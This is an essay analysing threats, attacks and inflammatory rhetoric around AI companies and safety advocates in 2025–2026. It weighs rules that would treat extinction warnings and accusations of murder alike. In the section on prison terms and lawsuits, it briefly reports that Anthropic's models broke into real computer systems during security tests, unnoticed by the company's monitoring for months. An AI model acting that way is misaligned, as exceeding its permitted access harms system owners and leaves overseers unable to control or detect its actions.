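Two days later, two people allegedly fired at Altman's house from a car, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Police booked them for negligent discharge of a gun. Some journalists counted this as a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI told Fox News, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the incident had no connection with him and that nothing suggested his home was the target. Unless new evidence appears, the shooting shouldn't count as an attack on an AI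 builder.

### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI

Five months before the firebombing, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place because of a threat attributed to Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that in November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another member who wouldn't let him have the group's money, and that he made statements renouncing nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, informed the police and warned the security staff of the large AI companies. On the morning of 21 November, members found his home unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop still there.

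Kirchner was due in court that morning over a blockade of OpenAI's doors, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest when he didn't appear. People who called the police that day said he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said it feared he might be dangerous to himself or others, but that it knew of no specific threat and hadn't believed he owned a weapon. He was still missing in April 2026, and he isn't known to have harmed anyone at an AI company.

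This case has a much clearer link than the attack on Altman's home to the accusation that AI builders are committing murder. On a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner said he wanted to find a prosecutor who would charge OpenAI's executives "with attempted murder of eight billion people". Stop AI called its blockades an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Kirchner's fellow founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote a month before the podcast that if people treated AI developers with precautions that matched the danger, many developers would get a bullet in the head.

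The Techdirt article is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has criticised the movement for years, but these are the campaigners' own words. They don't fully explain Kirchner's behaviour. He had been accusing OpenAI of attempted murder for at least a year while he sat in front of its doors and waited for the police to take him away. He broke with nonviolence during a quarrel about money. He may also have thought he had little to lose, since he had said on the same podcast that a criminal record doesn't matter to people who will soon be dead. That reasoning depends on the prediction and its deadline, not on any accusation.

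Weiss-Blatt also mentions a more violent group, the Zizians, who came out of the same Californian circles that worry about AI. The authorities have linked people around the group to several killings since 2022. The victims include a landlord and a border agent, but nobody who was building AI, and the known disputes were not about AI.

### Data centres, jobs and private grievances

In early April 2026, days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. Gibson, who had just backed a plan for a data centre in his district, found a note under the doormat that read "No data centers". Police had announced no suspect or motive when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* appeared that month.

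The note suggests a local dispute. People who live near planned data centres complain about noise, higher electricity bills and pressure on the water supply. Most of these complaints would apply even if the data centres had nothing to do with AI. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a group at Princeton University that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year in which people threatened or harassed local officials over data centres or AI policy. Most opponents use their votes instead. Residents of a town of about 12,000 people near St Louis voted out every incumbent on their council after it approved a data centre.

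Anger about jobs is common in surveys but harder to find in the record of attacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Stanford report in which nearly two-thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Neither the Indianapolis note nor the published parts of Moreno-Gama's document mentions work. People who fear for their jobs may be more willing to excuse an attack than to carry one out.

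The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee, carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Police did not arrest the man, who may have been making a threat, passing on a rumour or suffering from a delusion.

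In the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin its employees' children. He called this "punishment" for something he believed had been stolen. The threat is as vicious as any other in the record, but it has no evident connection with warnings of AI extinction.

In a third case, on a Friday in August, a user told Claude that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and named Amodei as his target. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), which draws on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September. Anthropic wouldn't show officers the messages, citing its own policy, which made it harder for outsiders to judge what he had meant.

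Abrams looks beyond AI companies in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, published in November 2026 by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network. She distinguishes two groups who spread hostility to technology on social media. Some have a purely technological goal, such as destroying AI or the whole industrial system. Others belong to existing extremist movements and use complaints about technology to win support for their wider aims.

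Anti-technology extremists tend to describe technology as a single "mega-machine" that turns people into cogs. Theodore Kaczynski is their main modern source, and versions of his ideas turn up among violent anarchists, eco-fascists and other environmental extremists. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that doesn't exist yet, whereas Kaczynski wanted to bring down the factories and power stations around him. Someone can still absorb both sets of ideas online.

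Abrams argues that this material could lead some people to attack technology and draw others to older extremist groups. She also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. That association doesn't show that fear of technology leads to attacks. People who are frightened or angry about many things may score high on both measures, and telling a pollster that violence can be justified is very different from making a petrol bomb. Her article is about hostility to technology, so it gives no indication of how posts accusing regulators of killing patients might affect readers.

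### Threats against advocates, critics and legislators

The most specific report of a threat on the other side comes from its target, Gary Marcus, who wrote in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, "One investor today called for violence against me." He added that another investor had lied about him. He didn't identify either investor or repeat what they said. Nothing in the post connects the threat with delayed cures or the word "murder". Marcus has also spent years arguing that AI companies oversell their products, which could easily anger their investors.

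Mowshowitz also says that people have threatened Yudkowsky and others who worry about AI, especially since the 2023 article about airstrikes. He quotes many taunts but no threats. His unsupported remark about accelerationists who threaten people over delayed cures is still the only direct link between threats and the claim that slowing AI kills people.

Some of the abuse of safety advocates comes from people even more alarmed about AI than they are. Stop AI's account called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer". Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of the argument about extinction from AI began. The protester who shouted at Neil Buddy Shah also belonged to Stop AI.

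Journalists don't appear to have reported any physical attack on a safety advocate over AI, or any arrest for threatening one. Advocates here include PauseAI's staff and the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, has received many death threats. A jury convicted one sender in 2022, but that man was angry about a bill on vaccinating teenagers. Wiener's experience shows that a legislator can need protection because of a law about medicine. Sponsors of an AI pause might need it too if people came to see the pause that way.

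### Subpoenas, election money and the Antichrist

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported a California law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans. He said OpenAI demanded the private messages he had exchanged about the law with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News found that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

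OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit at the time by Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more ordinary profit-making company. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was paying its critics. Encode said Musk wasn't funding it. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for hidden coordination in the lawsuit, but that doesn't easily justify demanding messages about a state safety law. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem "great".

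A subpoena may force a group with a handful of employees to spend much of its budget on lawyers, though it injures nobody. When the firebomb hit Altman's gate the following April, Calvin was among the first to condemn the attack despite the subpoena, calling it "beyond disturbing and awful".

Campaigners have used subpoenas too, though on a smaller scale. In November 2025 a member of the legal team defending Stop AI's protesters served one on Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The group wanted him to testify at the blockaders' trial about the danger of extinction.

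The federal government joined in during October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology his company was building. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit one's own company, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of dishonesty, not of killing people. But he helped write the government's AI policy, so his accusation could do a company or a charity more damage than an insult from a stranger. When TechCrunch asked nonprofit leaders that month about Sacks and the subpoenas, many would talk only anonymously.

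Two months later President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order put pressure on states that had passed such laws or were considering them.

Accelerationists and AI companies also have far more money for elections than they did when Andreessen wrote his manifesto. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. The fund's advertisements attacked his earlier job at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, and didn't accuse him of killing patients. The fund evidently thought voters would care more about immigration than about delayed cures.

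Safety advocates also have financial backing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is a large sum for a campaign group, but less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025.

The harshest words came from Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian tradition who deceives the world before its end, and recordings reached the press. Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering a world government as protection. He said this figure might have been a mad scientist in an earlier century, but would now be someone who wants to stop science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta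 Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He also joked that Andreessen couldn't be the Antichrist because the Antichrist is popular.

Thiel named Yudkowsky, a living man, as the kind of person who might bring about the reign of evil. He didn't accuse him of murder or ask anyone to hurt him, and most ticket buyers presumably took the lectures as speculative theology. But the nearly 40 percent of Americans who told pollsters that they were living in the end times might take the remark more literally. By Benesch's measures, it is more personal than anything in Andreessen's manifesto, though it doesn't suggest that an attack would save lives. Nobody is known to have acted on it.

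Companies have also begun to watch their opponents more closely. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw found that Anthropic had advertised for an analyst to investigate threats that included "terrorism, crime, activism". One of its security managers said in a podcast that a monitoring service gave the company an hour's warning when organisers moved a protest forward, so an executive was able to leave by another route. Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour over time, and several people involved in the incidents it reported to the police were already on its list.

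After the events of April, a company would be negligent not to do some of this. Avoiding a crowd doesn't harm the people in it. Listing activism beside terrorism is more troubling, because peaceful campaigners may reasonably wonder whether a file on them exists and who else will read it. Stop AI and PauseAI organise the kind of protests such an analyst would follow.

### Calls to punish advocates after April 2026

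Within days of the firebombing, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". According to Mowshowitz, at least one person called for an end to "non-expert activism", and others treated any statement that AI might kill everyone as a call to violence. That standard would also require Altman and Musk to stop repeating their own warnings.

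Mowshowitz says some people went as far as implicitly calling for violence against advocates or wanting the government to jail them for what they had said. He cites posts by Andreessen and a pseudonymous user called spor as examples. He links to the posts without quoting them, so his essay doesn't show exactly what Andreessen proposed.

American courts would be very unlikely to allow such prosecutions. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. Arguing for a treaty in a book falls far short of that standard. No prosecutor appears to have charged an advocate over the attack on Altman's home, and neither PauseAI nor Stop AI was publicly accused of planning it.

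The attack also had less formal consequences for activist groups. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was on her way to meet members of Congress and hold a demonstration when reporters began asking her about it. She said people had "smeared" her group by linking it to the attack. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told Goldman that some of the group's members had become anxious about being associated with the case. Sizemore thought this made peaceful organising more important, because it gives frightened people something else to do.

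### Prison terms and lawsuits against AI builders

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, people who broke the ban on superintelligence could go to prison. The ban covers funding as well as development, so an investor such as Andreessen might be at risk along with the engineers he pays. Stop AI, Kirchner's old group, had proposed a harsher penalty, which it later deleted, of life imprisonment for exceeding 10^25 operations, the same threshold at which the bill's temporary pause would begin.

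Senators aren't proposing to imprison safety advocates, as an accelerationist could fairly point out, but the bill would punish people only for what they did after Congress had forbidden it. The calls in April to jail advocates were about things they had already said lawfully. A builder who thinks the ban is unjust also has lobbyists, a vote and a good chance of winning.

Members of Congress can pressure a company without passing a law. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Rep. Casar's office pressed it for explanations and found its response "troubling on its own terms". The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and Casar complained in his letter that nothing in the response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem. Anthropic has now been accused of fear-mongering by the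 White House and of carelessness by a member of Congress, in addition to facing threats against its staff.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to block further work on the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

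The plaintiffs use the extinction warning as a legal argument, without accusing anyone of murder. They have to persuade a judge, and the companies can answer them with evidence. That makes the lawsuit the closest equivalent on this side to OpenAI's subpoenas, although here the defendants have the larger budgets. A win for the plaintiffs would cost the companies far more than the subpoenas cost Encode.

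### What the imbalance in attacks can show

The known cases rest on very different kinds of evidence, and few of them involve an accusation of murder.

| Case | Apparent grievance | Accusation of murder | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's home | Extinction | None in the published extracts | FBI affidavit |
| Threats attributed to Kirchner | Extinction, after a quarrel over money | Yes, against OpenAI | Stop AI and callers to police |
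| Shots at Gibson's home | A data centre | None known | Gibson |
| Threat to Anthropic employees' children | An alleged theft | None known | Wall Street Journal |
| Claude user who named Amodei | Unknown | None known | Anthropic's report to police |
| Investor's call for violence against Marcus | Unknown | None known | Marcus |
| Accelerationist threats against opponents of AI | Delayed cures | Yes, but with no example | Mowshowitz |

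People who build or support AI are currently in more physical danger than people who want to slow it. Two builders or supporters have had their homes attacked, and no safety advocate is known to have. Threats can easily go unreported, but a firebombing of Eliezer Yudkowsky's house would have been widely covered, so poor reporting can't explain the whole gap.

Uneven reporting could explain much of the difference in known threats. Anthropic has a security centre that records suspicious behaviour and passes it to the police, whose records journalists can then request. A campaign group with five organisers is more likely to just delete a threatening message. Some targets keep quiet to avoid attracting imitators. Others have a reason to speak up, since threats win sympathy. Marcus presented the threat he received as a sign that his opponents were "feeling the heat".

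The gap is much weaker evidence of which message is more inflammatory. Only one of the physical attacks appears to have been about extinction. Even if believers in the two predictions were equally likely to attack someone, a single attack would have to be aimed at one side or the other. Including Gibson's and Kirchner's cases adds little, because three incidents would still all be aimed at the builders' side by chance one time in eight, and the shots at Gibson's home were probably about something else.

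The audiences also differ greatly in size. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Nobody seems to have polled people on whether delaying AI is murder, but the number who believe it must be far smaller. As an invented example, suppose 30 million people take the extinction warning seriously and one in ten million of them turns violent. That would produce three attacks on average. Now suppose 300,000 people believe that delaying AI is murder, and they are ten times as likely to turn violent, or one in a million. That would produce 0.3 attacks on average, with about a three in four chance of none.

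So the absence of attacks on advocates doesn't show whether Andreessen's accusation is harmless or much more dangerous per believer. Those invented figures aren't evidence that it is more dangerous, either.

Accelerationists also have easier access to power. When a legislature considers a law they dislike, they can fund a candidate, call the White House or hire a lawyer. Someone in Texas who thinks a few companies are about to kill his family may feel he has no comparable influence, even though campaigners now have a bill in Congress and a case in court. Terrorism researchers would expect that feeling to matter whether or not he is right about the companies.

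## Applying one standard to both sides

The record of attacks can't show which message is more inflammatory, so people have mostly argued about the words themselves. Some think the rhetoric is alike on both sides. Others think extinction warnings are worse because attackers have cited them. One could also argue that the murder charge is worse because it implies that somebody is guilty. Some people think no speaker is to blame for a stranger's crime.

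### Four views of who is to blame

Mowshowitz thinks the two kinds of rhetoric are alike. He condemns people on his own side who call AI builders murderers, and also the accelerationists who, he says, have called for violence because they think delaying a cure is murder. The best argument for his view is that a listener hears much the same thing in both cases, that certain people are causing a vast number of deaths and won't stop. Someone who wants a person to punish cares little whether the deaths come from disease or AI.

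But one kind of speech can be more common than the other even if both are equally bad. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) reports that after the attack on Altman's home, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that only the community worried about extinction makes a habit of calling people like him murderers and traitors. Andreessen, an accelerationist, also used the word "murder" in his manifesto, but he didn't apply it to anyone in particular.

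Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave a mild version of the view that extinction warnings are worse. In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Angelo (2026) quotes him saying, a week after the attack, that some of the conversation about AI "is not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He complained that "doomers" have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He also mocked people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours at the beach, and said companies should explain better how AI will help ordinary families.

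The investor Garry Tan was blunter, calling the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt suggests that talk of imminent doom could lead to such an attack by reaching vulnerable people, who come to see almost any act as a small sacrifice compared with the end of the world.

The best evidence for this view is that Moreno-Gama, the accused man, told a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race, as Abrams reports. No known attacker has cited delayed cures as a reason for an attack.

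In RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, Wes Martin argues that people should tone down "doomer rhetoric" because unstable listeners may hear a call to arms. He reports that Moreno-Gama borrowed phrases from Amodei, including "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. Yet Martin says Amodei bears no responsibility for the violence. That seems right, but by the same standard, Yudkowsky isn't responsible just because an attacker quotes him.

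Martin also writes that Moreno-Gama's blog accused Altman of murder, without backing it up. Martin doesn't explain whose death Moreno-Gama meant. The published extracts from the document he was carrying contain no such accusation, but the blog makes it harder to use him as an example of someone moved by a prediction alone.

No prominent writer seems to have argued at length that the murder charge is worse than the extinction warning, but the argument is easy to make. People can respond to a prediction by asking for a law, a safety test or more research, but an accusation of ongoing murder implies that somebody deserves punishment, which is a reason to attack even if the attack would save nobody. Those who hear the accusation may also feel obliged to step in. In a press release for the morning he disappeared, Kirchner said he had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, because letting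 it continue was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved.

This argument is stronger against Kirchner's words than against the manifesto, which doesn't identify a murderer. A frightening prediction may be more dangerous than an accusation of murder when the prediction has an obvious target and the accusation doesn't.

Tenobrus, a pseudonymous writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly defends the view that neither speaker is to blame. He rejects the idea of "stochastic terrorism", which holds that someone who vilifies a group makes it likely that some unknown listener will attack its members. He calls the term "unfalsifiable" and says people use it only to blame their opponents for crimes those opponents had nothing to do with. He objects equally when Democrats accuse Republicans of it, when Republicans accuse Democrats, and when anyone accuses AI safety advocates.

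He is right that the idea has no natural limit. Almost any serious criticism of a powerful person, even if correct, slightly raises the chance that someone will attack him. If raising that chance were enough for blame, it would be wrong to report that a company's product was killing its customers.

Another user replied to Tenobrus with "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", the words traditionally attributed to Henry II before four of his knights killed Thomas Becket. Tenobrus answered that this was straightforward incitement. But the king gave no order, and the knights inferred what he wanted. People call it incitement because of who was speaking and who was listening, so blame can't be judged from the words alone.

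The blogger elevin11, in *Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"*, accepts half of this view, crediting the writer Scott Alexander with a thorough case against the term and agreeing that the government shouldn't punish such speech unless it directly incites a crime. But elevin11 thinks everyone else should shun people who endorse violence, as employers and neighbours once shunned members of the Ku Klux Klan, and should let them back if they apologise. To prevent witch hunts, elevin11 would apply this only to literal threats and open calls for violence, not hints. John Sherman's remark about burning down laboratories would qualify, but Andreessen's manifesto and Yudkowsky and Soares's book would not. The Center for AI Safety's decision to part with Sherman is roughly the response elevin11 has in mind.

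A speaker who isn't to blame for an attack may still have a reason to be careful. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risks, said it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack on Altman. He added that people can misread arguments about such high stakes "as justification for extreme action", so the community has to keep working to prevent it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Accelerationists who talk about millions of dead patients have the same reason to be careful, although no attack has yet prompted them to think about it.

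### Andreessen's own standard

According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of his post, Andreessen said after the attack that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for violence by their followers. If he means that, he should accept the same rule for himself. Suppose someone shot a regulator because the agency had held back a medical AI, and left a note calling the delay "a form of murder", the phrase Andreessen used in his manifesto. By his own standard, he would share responsibility for the shooting.

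He could reply that he leads no cult and has no followers, but Yudkowsky and Soares could say the same, and Andreessen ends his manifesto with an invitation to "join us" and a list of patron saints. His standard would also cover people he presumably doesn't want to prosecute, such as Altman and Musk, who have spent years telling the public that AI might destroy humanity.

Ball made the subtler complaint that when safety advocates' leaders condemn violence, it sounds like the "this is not financial advice" that people add before giving financial advice. Some condemnations do focus on tactics. Soares, for example, warned that killing for a cause makes leaders feel they would be "caving to terrorists" if they supported that cause. Mowshowitz thinks critics demand the impossible, because they attack people for condemning violence in slightly the wrong way. If a weak condemnation of violence counts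 against Soares, Andreessen's failure to condemn it at all in his manifesto must count against him too.

### Altman's appeal and the reply to it

On the day of the firebombing, Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. "Words have power too," he wrote, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He said someone had warned him that an "incendiary" article about him had made things more dangerous, and that he had brushed the warning aside. He ended by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while they debate AI.

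*Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) describes the article as a *New Yorker* profile with many anonymous complaints about Altman's honesty. Those complaints have little to do with extinction, and Moreno-Gama had been posting against AI since 2024. Altman soon said he regretted the word "incendiary", but his use of it shows how easily a plea for calm can extend to ordinary reporting.

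Casey Newton replied in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* that AI companies' own leaders had made the debate more heated. Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought these warnings were sincere, and couldn't see what toning them down would mean when the people giving them were more convinced than ever.

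Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* makes the same reply to Lehane, less charitably. It treats the warnings as partly a sales tactic and quotes Altman, who once described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us". But Altman gave his 2015 warning months before he helped found OpenAI, so he had no AI company to advertise. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that other company leaders also gave such warnings before they had anything to sell.

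Altman's appeal is hypocritical only if he is asking people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone. He can consistently ask them to stop accusing AI builders of murder, because his own warnings are predictions and he calls no one a murderer in them. Lehane, who works for Altman, comes closer to making the first request when he complains about the "thoughts and ideas" people put out.

Newton also thinks people who can restrain AI companies with votes and laws are much less likely to become violent, but OpenAI lobbied against California's safety bill and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. The AI Daily Brief cites research suggesting that people support political violence less when they believe democratic channels work. If so, a company that wants fewer attacks might achieve more by accepting some regulation than by asking its critics to soften their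 language.

### Mowshowitz's line between cause and blame

Mowshowitz would let people describe what they think will happen as starkly as they like, provided they believe it. They may say that one thing will follow from another if they think it more than about 90 percent likely. Otherwise, they should give their actual estimate. He wants people to give up moral condemnation of their opponents and remarks that make an attack sound natural or deserved.

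His examples come from people worried about AI. The right-hand column of the table supplies equivalents for people worried about delay.

| | Worried about extinction | Worried about delayed cures |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: cause and effect | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | "If we pause for a year, patients will die" |
| Acceptable: an estimate | "There is a 10 percent chance of extinction" | "A pause would probably cause 600,000 deaths" |
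| Acceptable: a harsh word for a thing | Advanced AI is a "weapon of mass destruction" | A pause is a public health disaster |
| Unacceptable: a harsh word for a person | AI builders are "mass murderers" | Regulators are murderers |
| Unacceptable: making an attack sound deserved | The labs "brought this on themselves" | Safety advocates had it coming |
| Unacceptable: making an attack sound natural | An attack is the "inevitable result" of not stopping the labs | Grieving families were bound to snap |

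Mowshowitz thinks the phrases he calls unacceptable persuade nobody and carry too much risk. He makes an exception for people who are legally murderers, and he is open to arguments that he has misclassified a particular phrase.

Several people who blamed safety advocates for the attack on Altman broke the same rules. Tan's "predictable endpoint of an ideology" has the same form as "inevitable result", but Tan blames the attacker's supposed allies instead of his victim. Newton came close to breaking the rules when he asked whether people shouldn't be expected to "freak out" about a threat to humanity, though he added "non-violently" and said plainly that Altman didn't deserve to be attacked.

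Mowshowitz's line between cause and blame would require people on both sides to keep a sincere moral belief to themselves, or at least to express it in milder words. Someone who thinks an AI company is knowingly gambling with everyone's life could say that the gamble will probably fail, but not how wicked it would be. An accelerationist who thinks officials are letting patients die out of cowardice would face the same restriction. That is a lot to ask, but people often do it in courtrooms and parliaments, where they have to argue with opponents they despise.

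### Testing four rules

A fair rule must treat both sides the same way and shouldn't stop people from saying important things that may be true. The table shows how four simple rules apply to statements from both sides.

| Statement | No predictions of mass death | No calling opponents murderers | No naming individuals as culprits | No calls for violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto: slowing AI "will cost lives" | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
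| Manifesto: preventable deaths are "a form of murder" | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Book title: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Altman in 2015: AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kirchner: charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder | Allowed | Forbidden | Borderline | Allowed |
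| Protester to Shah: "murderer" | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Thiel: a modern Antichrist would be someone like Yudkowsky | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Taunt to a campaigner: "why don't you go bomb a data center?" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A rule against predicting mass death would treat both sides alike, but it would do serious harm. It would have silenced the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen disagrees with such warnings and would still have been free to say so. The public would then hear only from people who think there is nothing to fear.

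The rule would silence many experts. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. On the other side, the rule would have kept RAND from publishing its estimate that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars might lead to half a million deaths. Someone Mowshowitz quotes argues that critics who want such a rule must believe either that no new technology could ever threaten humanity or that nobody may mention it if one does.

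Ball thinks extinction warnings are dangerous because of their certainty, which suggests a gentler rule that allows only hedged predictions. Under that rule, both the book's title and Andreessen's "any deceleration" would need rewriting. People should admit the doubts they have, but the rule would make Yudkowsky and Soares feign doubt. It also might not calm a dangerous listener much, because someone prepared to kill for the greater good is likely to calculate that a 10 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 830 million deaths on average.

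The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch would discourage activism by non-experts instead, because he thinks experts are already giving the warnings and each additional activist adds more risk of violence than benefit. By the same reasoning, Andreessen should leave warnings about delayed cures to medical researchers. Neither restriction is attractive in a democracy, where people without expertise vote on the laws and their lives depend on the result.

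**A rule against calling opponents murderers** would apply to both sides and still allow every prediction. Little would be lost, because an accuser with evidence that someone knew people would die and didn't care could still publish that evidence. But such accusations may sometimes help. Kramer called Fauci a murderer during the AIDS epidemic, and his fury may have helped speed up drug testing.

The rule is easy to evade if it covers only the word "murderer". When Stop AI was promoting a blockade of OpenAI in 2024, Reichstadter wrote, "These people want to see you dead." He didn't use the word, but he accused OpenAI's staff of the intention that makes a killing murder. Andreessen could also say that he called deaths murder but didn't call anyone a murderer. A sensible version would forbid saying or implying, without evidence, that opponents want people to die or don't care whether they do.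 Reichstadter's statement would break that rule, and so would Andreessen's remark that elites have a "nihilistic wish" for "more suffering and death".

A general rule against naming individuals as culprits would protect the powerful, though it sounds prudent after the "wanted" posters that preceded the killings of abortion doctors. Under such a rule, Newton couldn't have quoted Altman's old statements against him, and opponents of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act couldn't say that Sanders and Casar would be responsible for the deaths it caused. The rule would also be uneven, because it would allow Andreessen's accusation of murder, which names nobody, while anyone who criticises the handful of people running the largest AI companies would quickly break it.

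A much narrower rule, against publishing where people live, would achieve most of the benefit. After the second incident near Altman's home, the *San Francisco Standard* published his address and a picture of the house, and people who disagree about almost everything else condemned it. Readers need to know what Altman, a senator or a campaigner says and decides, but not where they live.

**Neither side should call for violence.** Nearly everyone accepts this rule, and following it requires almost no sacrifice. It covers Sherman's remark about burning down laboratories, the investor who, according to Marcus, called for violence against him, and people who dare safety advocates to prove their sincerity with a bomb.

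The rule has to allow governments to enforce laws. Otherwise it would forbid both Yudkowsky's proposal about airstrikes and an accelerationist's request that police remove protesters from a laboratory's doors.

The weakness of this rule is that it would have made little difference so far, since Moreno-Gama seems to have found his reasons in writing that didn't call for violence.

These rules leave out whether a statement is true and whether the speaker has tried to find out. Most people would forgive someone who shouted "murderer" at an actual murderer. So anyone whose words might get another person attacked has a special duty to check first that they are true. Andreessen and Stop AI both made their accusations without offering evidence of what anyone intended. Yudkowsky and Soares may be wrong, but they wrote a book explaining their reasons.

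### Rewriting the accusations

It takes little effort to remove the murder charge from either side's statement and keep the claim about deaths. Andreessen could have written:

> We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives. People will die of diseases and in accidents that AI could have prevented.

The first sentence is his own. The second keeps his claim that these people would have lived if AI had come sooner, and removes only the word "murder". His point about saving lives stays the same. A more careful writer would also replace "any deceleration" with a particular policy and estimate how many deaths it would cause.

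Stop AI described its blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". It could have written:

> We blocked OpenAI's doors to slow the company down. We believe that the superintelligence it is trying to build would kill every living thing on earth.

This version is just as alarming and still names the company, but it leaves out the suggestion that OpenAI's staff are trying to kill people. Stop AI had no evidence for that, and suggesting it made the group easier to dismiss.

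Both rewrites can still include moral criticism. Andreessen could add that legislators who want a pause owe patients an honest estimate of how many will die waiting. Stop AI could add that no company has the right to take such a risk with other people's lives. Someone accused of murder can only deny it, but these criticisms, though serious, can be answered. A legislator can publish the estimate, and a company can explain why it thinks the risk is small or submit to a regulator.

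The rewritten statements would still frighten people. A man who believes that OpenAI is about to kill his family could decide to stop its staff without thinking they are wicked, and a woman whose husband is dying may not care whether the officials delaying his treatment mean well. Removing the accusation gives such people one less reason to attack someone and barely changes what either side is trying to say, but only better evidence or a safer policy could reduce the fear itself.
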